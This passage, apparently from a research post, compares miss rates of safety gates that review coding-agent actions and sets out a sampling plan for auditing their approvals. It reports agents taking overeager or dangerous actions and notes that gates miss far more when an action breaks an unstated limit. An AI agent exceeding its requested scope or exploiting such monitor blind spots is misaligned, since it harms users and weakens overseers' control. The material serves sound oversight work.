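The table leaves out some narrower tests of data theft and prompt injection, where miss rates were lower still.

| Miss rate | Gate and source | Test cases | What counted as bad | Which bad actions counted | Adversarial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | Claude Code (Anthropic) | Synthetic attacks in real coding sessions | Built as an attack | All attacks, including some Anthropic had seen | Yes |
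| 10% | Codex (Trębacz and colleagues) | Synthetic overeager actions | Built to be dangerous | All test cases | No |
| 11% | Claude Code (Anthropic) | Planted commands | Clearly dangerous | All planted commands | No |
| 17% | Claude Code (Anthropic) | Real sessions | Someone denied or flagged it | The 52 collected | No |
| 54%, 80%, 93% | Claude Code, Qwen Code, Codex (Yang and colleagues) | Ambiguous operations tasks | Outside the reference answer | Those a reviewer judged | No |
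| 70% | Claude Code (Ji and colleagues) | Ambiguous operations tasks | Outside the reference judgement | Those the reviewer received | No |
| 81% | Claude Code (Ji and colleagues) | The same tasks | The same | All, including those that skipped review | No |

Tests of Claude Code alone found miss rates from 7% to 81%. The tests used different versions of it, but the choice of cases probably explains most of the range. The lowest rates came from tests where the action itself was dangerous, and the highest from tests where an action was bad because it broke a limit that the request often left out. When Yang and colleagues stated the limits, miss rates fell to between 8% and 26%, close to the rates for obviously dangerous actions.

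The adversarial test had the lowest rate in the table, perhaps because openly malicious actions are easier to recognise than a well-meant deletion of the wrong files. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic. The choice of denominator matters less than the choice of cases, but the denominator still explains the 11-point gap between the two results from Ji and colleagues.

### An audit plan for 10,000 approvals a day

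Suppose a gate approves 10,000 actions a day and blocks about 80. On an average day, 8.5 of the approvals are wrong and 41.5 of the blocks are right, so the true miss rate is 17%. The gate's owner doesn't know this rate, and has people read every block and 300 approvals a day for 30 days.

If they choose the approvals at random, they will read 9,000 and find about eight wrong ones. That implies 8.9 wrong approvals a day and a miss rate of 18%, with a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 30%. At two minutes per approval, the audit takes 300 hours. Its estimate is about as precise as the one from Anthropic's 52 cases, but it includes mistakes that nobody had noticed.

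The owner can use the same hours better by reading more of the approvals that could do lasting damage. If 500 of 10,000 daily approvals delete something, send data out or change a shared system, the auditors might read 100 of these and 200 of the other 9,500. Each wrong approval they find then counts as five in the estimate if it came from the risky group, and as 47.5 if it came from the other group. *Selective Auditing* uses the same kind of weighting, giving an error more weight if the auditor was less likely to check it.

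If the auditors find 41 wrong approvals in the risky group and one in the other, the estimate is:

(41 × 5 + 1 × 47.5) / 30 = 8.4 wrong approvals a day

The miss rate is then 17%, with an interval of about 11% to 27%. The interval is only somewhat narrower because it depends heavily on the single case in the low-risk group. But the auditors now have 42 real misses to study instead of eight, and can turn them into new test cases.

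A model could help choose which approvals to read. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to rank claims that two models had accepted by how likely they were to be false. Depending on the dataset, 31% to 48% of the claims in the top tenth were false, compared with 5% to 18% in a random selection. The detector did much worse on unfamiliar datasets, so the owner should keep reading a random sample of the approvals that a detector ranks low.

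The owner also has to check the auditors, which can be done by mixing known wrong approvals into the cases they read and counting how many they catch. If they catch 80%, and a second person confirms every problem they report, the owner can divide the estimated 8.4 wrong approvals a day by 0.8, which gives 10.5 a day and a miss rate of 20%. Auditors should apply the same standard to approvals and blocks, preferably without knowing which decision the reviewer made. They also need facts the reviewer may have lacked, such as who owned a deleted branch. When a request was unclear, they should ask the user what it covered.

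A monthly audit is too slow to catch a sudden failure after an update, so the owner can also send 20 planted bad actions a day through the gate, in a setup that discards them after the verdict. If all 600 in a month are different, the owner can estimate the miss rate on those kinds of action to within about three percentage points. The owner should start a new count whenever the model or instructions change. Actions that never reach the reviewer need a separate sample, because an audit of approvals can't find them.

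### What a report of a miss rate should state

Yang and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a miss rate state how they labelled the actions, which limits the requests contained, and what the reviewer could see about each target. A reader also needs to know:

- the number of misses and of bad actions, with a confidence interval
- where the bad actions came from, and which kinds could not have entered the set
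- whether the total includes actions that skipped review, and whether it counts actions or whole sessions
- how many different scenarios there were, and how often each one ran
- who or what labelled the actions, and how often that labeller is wrong
- whether the developer had seen the test cases before adjusting the gate
- the false-block rate on comparable actions
- the versions of the actor, the reviewer and its instructions, and how the gate counts a refusal or a missing verdict
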